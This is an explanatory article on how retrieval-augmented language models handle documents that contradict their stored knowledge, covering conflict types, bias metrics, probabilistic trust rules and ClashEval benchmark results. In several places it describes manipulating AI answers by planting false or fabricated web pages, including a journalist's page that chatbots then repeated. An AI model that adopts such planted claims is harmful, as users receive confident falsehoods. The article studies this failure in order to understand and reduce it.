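# When misleading or outdated documents override what a language model correctly knows

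## What does it mean for a document to conflict with what a model knows?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can get a fact from two sources. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The other is a document that a user or a search engine has added to the model's input along with the question. Most commercial chatbots use both, and the two usually agree. When they disagree, the model still has to produce an answer, and neither source is labelled as the correct one.

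### Answering from the weights

A language model learns by predicting missing text. Knowing facts about President Franklin Roosevelt helps it fill the gaps in a sentence about his birth in January 1882, and over a very large number of such sentences, many facts end up in its weights as a by-product. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) studied T5, a Google model that had learned by filling in words deleted from web pages. The researchers trained T5 a little further on questions and answers, with no text to consult, and tested it on new questions, a task they called closed-book question answering. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the version with 220 million weights scored 29.1% and the version with 11 billion scored 50.1%.

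Stored knowledge is whatever a model can answer in this way, from its weights alone. Research papers call it parametric knowledge, parametric memory or the prior. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows that it comes from the training text. A small model completed 34.7% of a standard set of factual statements, but only 3.9% when its training text had been anonymised. Roberts and colleagues had already pointed out that training does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that a model missing a fact tends to produce a realistic-looking answer anyway.

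### Putting documents in the input

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words and had one network turn each passage into a list of numbers, a vector. A matching network turned the question into a vector too, and the system picked the five or ten passages whose vectors lay closest to it. A second model, the generator, received the question with a passage simply joined on and wrote the answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

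$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The weight p(z | x) measures how well a passage matches the question. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true, so a false passage that matches the question as well as a true one gets the same weight.

On Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, RAG scored 44.5%, compared with 34.5% for the 11-billion-weight T5 answering without retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues could update RAG's answers by swapping the Wikipedia index, without retraining the model. RAG still used the knowledge stored in its weights, and gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it.

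Most later systems drop the sum and paste the search results into the prompt under an instruction. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which tests how models handle wrong documents, took its standard wording from popular software libraries: "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question." The model then receives the question, instruction and documents as a single text. Unless a developer adds a separate check, any weighing of the document against stored knowledge happens as part of predicting the next word.

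### Why both sources go wrong

A model's stored knowledge goes out of date because its training data stops at some date. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which was released on 1 September 2026. The same page lists a cutoff of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is still on sale. Even these dates are less exact than they look, since Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of Haiku 4.5's training data at July 2025, five months after the listed cutoff.

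*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and finding the date at which their scores dropped. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped at September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model itself gave September 2021 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, partway in February 2023 and almost to zero in December 2024. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) had found that the effective cutoff varies between sources within one model's training data, so a model can be current on one subject and years behind on another. Outdated answers can have serious consequences. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a Meta model, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention, it answered from older, laxer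 American standards, with no sign of doubt and no mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024.

Documents can also be mistaken, satirical or fabricated. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, became notorious in 2024 for recommending that people eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Wu and colleagues note that the search had presumably returned mistaken or satirical pages. In 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found a website for an oil storage company with 850 employees and six global hubs, nearly all of it apparently fictional and built with a cheap AI tool. Google's summary presented the company as genuine and credited it with an award it had not demonstrably won. The same year the BBC journalist Thomas Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, described spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked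 him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's tools were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

These last two cases are not quite conflicts. Models probably had no stored answer about hot-dog-eating journalists, so the false page filled a gap in their knowledge. The more worrying case is an override, in which a model that would have answered correctly on its own gives a wrong answer after reading a document. That document may be fake, or it may be a superseded document, a genuine page whose claim was once correct but no longer is.

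### Three kinds of conflict

The usual classification comes from the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi et al., 2024), which distinguishes three types of conflict. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts the model's stored knowledge. For example, the model answers without documents that a library closes at five on Saturdays, but the page it is given lists three. In an inter-context conflict, documents contradict each other, as when a search returns two pages with different hours. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's stored knowledge is inconsistent, so it answers "five" when asked when the library closes but "three" when asked how late it stays open.

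Researchers still use this scheme. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, places its own subject within it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides the scheme further, splitting conflicts between documents into six types, including misinformation, changes over time and differences of perspective. Intra-memory conflict has had the least attention, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable studies of it. It still matters for understanding conflicts with documents, because a model with two stored answers has no single answer for a document to contradict.

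Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two main causes: changes in the world since training and planted misinformation. The model should follow an up-to-date document and reject a false one, but it may not be able to tell which it has been given. Xu and colleagues fairly criticize many proposed remedies for favoring either the document or the model's prior knowledge without distinguishing the causes.

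### The four cases

What ought to happen depends on who is right. Suppose that the library in fact closes at five.

| Closed-book answer | Document | What should happen | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (five) | Right (five) | Answer five | None in common use |
| Right (five) | Wrong (three) | Keep five | Override |
| Wrong (three) | Right (five) | Switch to five | Refused update |
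| Wrong (three) | Wrong (one) | Search further, or admit doubt | None in common use |

The case in the bottom row gets little attention, but it does occur. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o incorrectly answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when given a document altered to show that dose.

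A test that covers only one kind of conflict can't measure judgement. If an assistant that ignores every document were shown a hundred pages with the wrong closing time for libraries whose hours it had stored correctly, it would get all hundred right. If the libraries then changed their hours and posted the new ones, it would get all hundred wrong. *ClashEval*, by Wu and colleagues, is built around this point. On its news questions, GPT-4o answered 8.8% correctly with no document and 97.1% with the correct article. Ignoring every article would have protected it from any override but left it at 8.8%. An assistant that copies every page would accept every update, but any wrong page would override what it correctly knew.

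So two rates are needed. Write r(q) for the model's closed-book answer to a question q, and r(q | c) for its answer when it also receives a document c. Context bias is the rate at which a model sides with a wrong document against its own right knowledge. Prior bias is the rate at which it sides with its own wrong knowledge against a right document. Wu and colleagues define them as conditional probabilities:

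$$\text{context bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c)\text{ wrong} \;\mid\; c\text{ wrong},\ r(q)\text{ right}\,]$$

$$\text{prior bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c)\text{ wrong} \;\mid\; c\text{ right},\ r(q)\text{ wrong}\,]$$

The assistant that never reads the document scores 0 on context bias and 1 on prior bias, while the one that always copies it scores 1 on context bias and 0 on prior bias. A model that judges well when to trust the document would score low on both.

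Published figures need some care because they are calculated in different ways. The formulas count every wrong answer, including one that matches neither the document nor the closed-book answer, whereas many reported rates count only answers that match the incorrect source. Denominators also differ. *ClashEval*'s summary gives GPT-4o a context bias of 30.4%, but the model adopted a wrong document's answer in 60.8% of the cases where it had been right on its own. The summary figure is exactly half the larger one for all six models tested, presumably because the summary divides by both kinds of conflict together. Most readers are looking for the larger figure. Older papers often give a memorization ratio instead, which is the share of answers matching the stored one among those that match either source.

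### Finding out what a model knows

Both definitions depend on r(q), so they require deciding what the model knew beforehand. The simplest method is to ask the question without a document and mark the answer, but marking can be difficult. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. Some answers were correct but worded differently, and some questions had several good answers. Other questions, such as who is Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, had no fixed answer without a date. Marking an answer wrongly puts it in the wrong row of the table, so a correct refusal is counted as a refused update.

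Some studies don't test the model closed-book, that is, without a document. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which started this line of research, kept the questions that a model had answered correctly when given the true passage. The model could therefore read the answer in the passage, but it may not have known the answer without it.

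A single answer may also be a lucky guess. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, therefore asked each model for an answer and the background behind it, then returned that background as a document and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question because they judged that the model had no firm answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 changed 3.9% of its answers and the much smaller Vicuna-33B changed 16.6%.

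Another check is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes using semantic entropy for this. The researcher groups the sampled answers by meaning, takes the share p of each group, and computes −Σ p log p. Ten answers that all mean "five o'clock" give zero, and an even split between "five" and "three" gives one bit. Semantic entropy measures only how consistent the answers are, and a model can consistently give a wrong answer.

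Researchers can estimate a model's confidence with less computation by averaging its token probabilities. A model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Taken at face value, the average over an answer is a poor guide to accuracy. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o's closed-book answers had an average probability of 0.675, but only 46.7% of them were right. For Llama 3, the figures were 0.732 and 22.8%.

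### Building the conflict

Once researchers have the model's closed-book answer, they need a document that contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues introduced entity substitution, which replaces the answer in a true passage with another name or number. In their example, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The method is easy to apply and precise. Human graders judged 84% of the altered passages grammatical when the substitute came from another answer in the same dataset, compared with 98% of the original passages. But a grammatical passage can still be inconsistent, because the rest of the text fits the old answer. When Xie and colleagues changed the American capital to London, for example, the passage still mentioned the Washington Monument.

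*ClashEval* varies the size of the substituted error to see how large it has to be before a model rejects it. Wu and colleagues multiplied doses and sports records by factors from 0.1 to 10, and replaced names with versions that ranged from plausible to comical. Bob Green, for example, became Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

Xie and colleagues preferred counter-memory passages, which ChatGPT wrote from scratch to support an answer different from the model's own. One passage describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace, the seat of government and an official website. It contains no leftover details that point to Paris. The models they tested kept giving their stored answers when the passage was a crude swap, but readily switched to the passage's answer when it was well written, so results from one method do not carry over to the other.

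Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, objected that both methods are unrealistic. They took real passages from six question-answering datasets and kept the questions that a model got wrong without seeing the passage and whose passage contradicted its answer. For instance, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, where the passage has cholera. Which passages count as conflicts depends on the model. On Natural Questions, 54% did for Llama2-7B and 39% for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B. Because the document is always right in this design, it can show a model keeping a wrong answer despite the document, but not a document overriding a correct answer. A finding that models readily follow real documents and a finding that they fall for fabricated ones may therefore describe the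 same behavior.

Constructed tests also make conflict look more common than it is. Augenstein reports that conflicts with stored knowledge were rare in DRUID, a set of claims paired with pages retrieved from the web. A context bias of 60% on planted errors is a rate per conflict, so we can't use it to estimate how many of a chatbot's daily answers are wrong.

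## How far should a document change an answer?

Unlike a grader with an answer key, a model can't look up whether it should follow a document. It has only some confidence in its own answer and, at best, a rough estimate of how often documents of that kind are right. It can fairly be judged only on whether it combines the two correctly, and probability theory gives a rule for doing so.

### The odds rule

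Suppose a model is 80% confident that the library closes at five, but a web page gives three, and pages of that kind are right 90% of the time. Assume that five and three are the only possible times and that the page's errors are independent of the model's. Over 100 such questions, both would be right on 72, both wrong on 2, only the model right on 8, and only the page right on 18. The page is right in 18 of the 26 cases where they disagree, so the model should switch to three, but with 69% confidence rather than 90%.

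In general, let p be the model's confidence in its answer A, and let r now stand for source reliability, the probability that a source states the true answer to a question of a given kind. If the source asserts B, the odds of B against A after reading are

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{(1-p)\,r}{p\,(1-r)}$$

The first factor is the odds the model gave B before reading the document. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the source is to assert B when B is true than when A is true. For the library, the odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The odds exceed 1 exactly when r exceeds p, so the model should accept the document's answer only if the source's reliability is greater than the model's confidence in its own answer. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, use this rule to score a test in which a source contradicts the model and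 states its own reliability. A source with r = 0.75 should overturn an answer held at 70% confidence but not one held at 80%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made the right decision 64% of the time before any special training.

The number of possible answers, m, drops out of the rule if neither the model nor the source favors any particular wrong answer. The model then gives B a probability of (1 − p)/(m − 1), the source asserts B by mistake with probability (1 − r)/(m − 1), and the two divisors cancel. The likelihood ratio alone does depend on m. It is 3r/(1 − r) on the four-option questions that Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) used in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing and should have no effect, and one that is right 10% of the time should push the model away from whatever it names. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should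 add 5.89 to the log odds. It added 1.46 in a small Qwen model and 0.40 in a small Gemma model, and both moved toward the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was zero.

B can be more likely than A and still not be likely enough to state. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) shows that if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, a system should answer only when its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right. With five possible answers, p = 0.4 and r = 0.5, B is 1.5 times as likely as A but only 41% likely to be right, because the three answers that nobody proposed have a combined probability of 31%. In this case, the model should search further or say it is unsure.

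The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p. If p were set to GPT-4o's overconfident average token probability on *ClashEval*, 0.675, the model would keep its own answer over that of a source that is right 60% of the time, even though the source is right more often than the model.

The model should also count its confidence only once. The likelihood ratio for the document doesn't depend on how sure the model was, because the prior odds already include that confidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) estimated how much weight nine models gave to their own prior odds on arithmetic problems when a user or a tool proposed an answer. The correct weight is 1, but the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.5, a model that is 95% sure of one of two answers behaves as if it were 81% sure.

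### Where the reliability figure comes from

The share of right documents, r, depends on where the documents come from and can't be determined from a single question. A hospital's internal handbook and the open web call for different values. Pham and Tran prove that if a rule ignores r, as "follow the document" and "trust your memory" do, its expected score is a straight line when plotted against r. The best achievable score is a curve that lies on or above every such line. A fixed rule can therefore be ideal for one collection of documents and poor for another, and tuning it changes which collections it handles poorly.

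Clues in the document itself also multiply the odds. If some feature, such as a missing author, is three times as common on wrong pages as on right ones, the library odds fall from 2.25 to 0.75 and the model should stay with five. A large shift in the model's predictions shows that it and the document conflict, but the size of the shift can be useless for judging which is wrong. A method called AdaCAD gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran ran it with wrong documents and found an average weight of 0.375 on questions where Llama's own answer was right and 0.367 where it was wrong.

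A reader who simply accepts a statement in effect sets r to 1, which makes the odds infinite for any p below 1. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the example of a coin. An observer who accepts as certain a source's claim that the coin lands heads 90% of the time will keep believing it whatever the later tosses show. An observer who thinks the source has a 60% chance of being right, and treats the claim as uninformative otherwise, predicts heads with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 and can still learn from the tosses.

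Often the reader doesn't know r and has to judge the source and the claim together. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models of this, the simpler one from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. It treats a source as either perfectly reliable, with probability t, or a randomizer that asserts B with probability ½ whatever the truth. If the reader gives B a prior probability h, then after the source asserts B its trust in the source becomes

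$$t' = \frac{h\,t}{h\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)}$$

Suppose a model is 95% sure of A, so that h = 0.05, and t = 0.4, which makes the source right 70% of the time overall. If the source reports B, the model's probability for B rises from 5% to 11%. The report also cuts t from 0.40 to 0.06, so the model should expect the source to be right only 53% of the time on other questions. This is sensible if A is true. If A is false, the model has lowered its trust in a good source for correcting it, and Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves this bootstrapping problem. Checking the source against questions with known answers would help, since the model's trust in it would no longer depend on the model's own beliefs.

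### Errors that cluster

So far the source's mistakes have been spread evenly over the wrong answers. Real mistakes often converge on one of them: a popular myth, last year's figure, a planted lie. Suppose there are five possible closing times and every mistaken page says three, because they all draw on an old timetable. If the library really closes at five, a page now says three with probability 1 − r, where before it was a quarter of that. The model's prior confidence in three is still only a quarter of the remaining 20%. The odds fall by a factor of m − 1:

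$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{(1-p)\,r}{(m-1)\,p\,(1-r)}$$

For the library this gives 2.25/4 = 0.56, so the model should keep its answer. The page would have to be more than 94% reliable for the model to adopt the page's answer instead.

Kawada and Kellis give the general form of the likelihood ratio as r/((1 − r)ν), where ν is the probability that a mistaken source lands on B in particular. This probability is 1/(m − 1) when errors spread evenly over the wrong answers and 1 when they all cluster on B. The odds also depend on the model's prior beliefs. If it already gave the whole 20% to three, as the only serious alternative, the odds would return to 2.25 despite the clustering. But that would be justified only if the model had a separate reason to suspect three. A model that saw the old timetable in its training data would be counting the same error twice, once in its prior beliefs and once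 in the document.

A planted page is the extreme case because its publisher chooses the falsehood, so the average accuracy of pages of that type is the wrong number to use. The relevant number is the probability that this particular claim would appear if it were false. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003) includes this probability in its definition of reliability. A source's true-positive rate is the probability that it reports a claim if the claim is true, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it reports the claim if the claim is false. Reliability is one minus the ratio of the false-positive rate to the true-positive rate. It is 0 for a randomizer, which is equally likely to report the claim whether it is true or false, 1 for a source that never reports the claim falsely, and in between for a partially reliable source.

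If a ranking site calls every paying customer the market leader, both its rates are 1 and its reliability is 0, even though it is right about the customer that does lead. A library notice board that misses half of all holiday closures but never announces a false one has a reliability of 1 for the closures it announces. Bovens and Hartmann assume that the reader knows both rates, in which case even a consistent liar is informative, because the reader can believe the opposite of what it says.

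### Repeated claims

Search engines usually return several pages, which often agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, a model is 95% sure of A, and each source is right 70% of the time. One document asserting B makes the odds of B to A 0.12. Each further independent document multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so they rise to 0.29 with two documents, 0.67 with three and 1.56 with four. The model should therefore switch to B after four documents, even though any one of them alone would be too weak to change its answer. If the documents are all copies of one source, they count as a single observation and the odds stay at 0.12.

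Bovens and Hartmann explain independence with a murder case. One witness says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but that doesn't support the story if the witnesses conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and the last two inferred the rest. An independent source reports what it has observed, without being influenced by other reports or by the facts behind them. On the web, a syndicated article is like witnesses who conferred, and a program can spot it by its wording. Several articles written from one press release are like witnesses who drew inferences from the same fact, but they may have hardly a sentence in common, so comparing their wording may not reveal the shared source.

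Usually the reader can't be sure which it has. Let c be the chance that all four pages derive from one original, and suppose that otherwise they are independent. The likelihood ratio for four pages asserting B is

$$\frac{c\,r + (1-c)\,r^4}{c\,(1-r) + (1-c)(1-r)^4}$$

With r = 0.7 and p = 0.95, a 10% chance of copying lowers the odds that B is true from 1.56 to 0.40. The model should switch to B only if the chance of copying, c, is below about 1.7%. The threshold is this low because four independent pages would all be wrong less than 1% of the time, while four copies of one original would all be wrong 30% of the time. Even a small chance of copying therefore removes most of the support that the pages' agreement gives B.

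Agreement between pages is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers, because independent mistakes are then less likely to coincide. With five possible answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, two independent pages that agree on B are enough to overturn an answer the model holds with 95% confidence, with odds of 1.15 to 1 in favor of B. If the errors cluster on B, it takes six pages.

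### When reading makes answers worse

A model that followed these rules would, on average, answer more accurately with documents than without them. Real models accept some wrong documents and reject some correct ones, so whether documents help overall depends on how often each error occurs.

Let a be the model's closed-book accuracy and q the share of documents that are right. Let w be the override rate, the share of right answers that a wrong document turns wrong, and u the rate at which the model accepts a right correction. Suppose that right documents never spoil right answers, that wrong documents never repair wrong ones, and that the documents' errors are unrelated to the model's. Reading then changes accuracy by

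$$(1-a)\,q\,u - a\,(1-q)\,w$$

The first term counts the corrections and the second the overrides. Reading hurts when a(1 − q)w exceeds (1 − a)qu, so the share of right documents at which it breaks even is

$$q^* = \frac{a\,w}{a\,w + (1-a)\,u}$$

For a model with a = 0.8, w = 0.6 and u = 0.9, q* is about 0.73. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 91.4% if 90% of its documents are right, but falls to 65% if half are.

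This formula contains the odds rule. If a model accepted right and wrong contradictions equally often, w and u would cancel and leave q* = a, so documents would have to be more accurate than the model to help. The model in the example can benefit from documents somewhat less accurate than itself because it accepts right corrections more readily than wrong ones. The more accurate a model is on its own, the more accurate its documents must be. With the same w and u, a model that is right half the time benefits if more than 40% of its documents are right, while one that is right 95% of the time needs more than 93% to be right.

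The figures Wu and colleagues report for GPT-4o (a = 0.467, w = 0.608, u = 0.903) put its break-even point at 37%. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the break-even point is low partly because GPT-4o got fewer than half of the questions right on its own. The researchers also planted errors at an artificially high rate, so *ClashEval* can be used to estimate w and u but not the q that a chatbot meets in practice.

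Kawada and Kellis derive the same threshold without assuming that wrong documents never help, and on arithmetic they sometimes did. Seeing a near miss raised the rate of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that models almost never solved alone, but lowered it from 100% to 40.8% on problems they always solved alone. For each of the nine models, a source of almost any fixed reliability up to 95% helped on some problems and harmed on others. Always consulting a source that was right 80% of the time lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points compared with consulting it only where it helped, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. Selective reading is therefore the sensible policy, but on these figures a developer who can choose only between always and never consulting the source should choose always.

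### Good's theorem

Reading a document can make a model's answer worse, which seems to contradict a theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that updates correctly. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct for the evidence it uses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs Good's reply and traces close forerunners to Frank Ramsey and to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931.

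The proof is short. Let the agent choose among acts j, let the hypotheses H_i be the ways the world might be, let E_k be the things the observation might show, and let u_ij be the utility of act j if H_i is true. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The agent on the left looks first and then picks the best act for what it sees, while the agent on the right picks one act in advance. The agent on the left could pick that same act whatever it saw, so it cannot do worse. In the library case, with two possible times and a utility of 1 for a right answer, the model gives whichever time is on the page, five or three. It is right with probability 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90, compared with 0.80 without the page. If the page were only 70% reliable, the model would answer five whatever it read and stay at 0.80.

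Ahmed and Salow set out the theorem's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. It updates by conditionalization, so its new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given what it has learned, and it knows in advance that it will update this way. Looking doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility or affect the facts on which success depends.

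The agent must also be free to disregard what it sees. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can harm agents who judge a policy by its worst-case expected value, if they have to act on that information. The same can happen with a language model. In one prompt, Wu and colleagues told the model to "absolutely strictly adhere" to the document and not to rely on previous knowledge. A model that obeyed would be exactly as accurate as its documents, so pages that are 70% reliable would lower its accuracy from 80% to 70%.

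Gathering information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971. The BBC's hot-dog experiment showed that publishers who know chatbots read the web have a reason to write pages for them, so reading the web may itself lower r.

Ahmed and Salow add a stranger counterexample, in which the agent can't tell exactly what it has observed. It looks at an unmarked clock with 60 positions and can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand points to 53, the agent's evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so it bets on even and loses. If the hand points to an even position, the evidence favors odd and the agent loses again, so it does better not to look. This account of the agent's evidence is disputed, but the example shows that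 the theorem assumes observers can tell exactly what they have observed.

For language models, misjudging reliability is the more ordinary failure. Suppose a model treats pages as 90% reliable when they are 70% reliable. It switches whenever a page contradicts its own answer, which is 80% reliable, so it expects to be right 90% of the time but is right 70% of the time. Good's inequality still holds by the model's own estimate. Ahmed and Salow stress that the theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation, given the agent's prior beliefs, and that the tip may mislead. If the model's reliability estimate r is wrong, the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain in actual accuracy. A model that takes every page at face value fails at an earlier step, because it doesn't conditionalize on anything it knows about its sources.

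The opposite mistake, underestimating a document's reliability, does less harm here. A model that treats 90% reliable pages as 70% reliable keeps its own answer and scores 80%, so it misses the improvement but does no worse than if it had not read them. Distrust does more harm when the model knows less about the subject. On recent news, where GPT-4o could answer very little without the article, a model that wrongly dismissed its sources would lose nearly all the accuracy it could have had.

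## How often does a wrong document override a right answer?

Published override rates run from about 1% to nearly 100%. The tests vary more than the models do. Researchers may plant a single false sentence or a page of invented evidence, and they may instruct the model to follow the document or to rely on its own knowledge. *ClashEval* is the best place to start because it gave the same six models both wrong documents and right ones.

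### ClashEval's results

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write questions from pages on Wikipedia, the Associated Press and UpToDate, a reference site for doctors. The questions covered drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. The paper reports 1,294 questions, although the six sets in its table add up to 1,278. The researchers made ten false versions of the document for each question with a numerical answer and three for each question about a name or place, about 10,000 in all. They asked each model the question on its own and then with a document. The table shows the results when the model and the document disagreed and one of them was right.

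| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Gave a third answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

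The last column covers right documents and the other three cover wrong ones. GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted corrections from right documents equally often, but GPT-4o adopted the answers in wrong documents nearly twice as often. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling right documents from wrong ones, not just more reluctant to change its answer. Llama 3 adopted fewer of these wrong answers than GPT-4o, but wrong documents often led it to a different wrong answer. In total, it lost 79.2% of its right answers, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4o and 41.5% for Claude Opus.

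The "context bias" figures in the paper's summary table are half these rates, apparently because the table pools equal numbers of the two kinds of conflict and so divides by twice as many cases. Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures support this reading. Claude Opus's overall accuracy is 74.3%, midway between its 58.5% with wrong documents and its 90.1% with right ones, and the other five models show the same pattern. A model that copied every document or ignored every document would have an overall accuracy of 50%. Llama 3 scored 50.0% and GPT-4o 61.5%.

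Some of the errors come from the test itself. Even when given the genuine page, GPT-4o got 5.9% of all questions wrong and 13.7% of those about drug doses. The answer key may also contain errors. One of the paper's examples gives the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 meters in speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which is impossible because it would require an average speed of more than 700 kilometers an hour.

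### Larger errors and firmer answers

Models deferred less to documents with larger errors. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus followed wrong documents "30% less" than GPT-4o when the errors were the same size, presumably 30 percentage points, matching the gap in the table. The olanzapine question, which GPT-4o answered with 20 mg instead of 30 mg when it had no document, is one example.

| Dose in the document | Compared with the reference | GPT-4o's answer |
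|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | One-tenth | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | Two-fifths | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | Correct | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | One and a half times | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | Ten times | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the genuine correction and rejected the three most extreme errors. It rejected a tenfold overdose, which a pharmacist would probably also catch, but accepted a dose 50% above the maximum. These cases show which errors the model accepts, though they aren't strictly overrides because its original answer was also wrong.

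Distance from the model's own answer can't be the whole explanation. The model rejected 12 mg and accepted 45 mg, although 12 mg is closer to its own answer of 20 mg by both difference and ratio. It may have seen many references to 20 mg doses in training, which would rule out a maximum of 12 mg but not one of 45 mg. A single closed-book answer would then understate what the model knows about the drug.

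An absurd name or place in a document sometimes led a model to the right answer. GPT-4o initially answered that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv, when the right answer was Simferopol. When a document gave Sevastopol, a real city nearby, GPT-4o accepted it. When the document gave "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, apparently inferring which name had been replaced.

GPT-4o's 60.8% is therefore an average over errors that range from subtle to ridiculous. The figure would be higher if the test used only subtle errors and lower if it used only ridiculous ones.

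Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. For the three models whose token probabilities they could see, Wu and colleagues plotted the rate of following the document against the average probability of the closed-book answer. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject, so raising the probability from 10% to 90% would lower the rate by between 8 and 36 points. The odds rule also predicts a decline, but a much sharper one. If all the documents were equally reliable, a model that followed the rule would accept every contradiction when its confidence was below their reliability and none when it was above. Some of the difference must come from the measurement, since average token probability is a poor guide to accuracy. Even so, Wu and colleagues were able to build a simple correction from these probabilities.

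Most of these results come from showing the model one document, whereas a search engine returns several. When Wu and colleagues added the four documents most similar to the question, GPT-4o's adoption of wrong answers fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its acceptance of right corrections fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. (The 58.2% comes from a repeat of the main experiment, so it gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.) Claude Opus's adoption of wrong answers fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and its acceptance of right corrections fell more, from 90.1% to 77.8%. Single-document tests may therefore overstate how easily a wrong document misleads a system that reads several, at least when the others don't repeat the error.

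### Why earlier studies disagree

Two earlier studies seem to give opposite answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the study by Longpre and colleagues, but followed it about 96% of the time in the study by Xie and colleagues. Both figures are slightly misleading.

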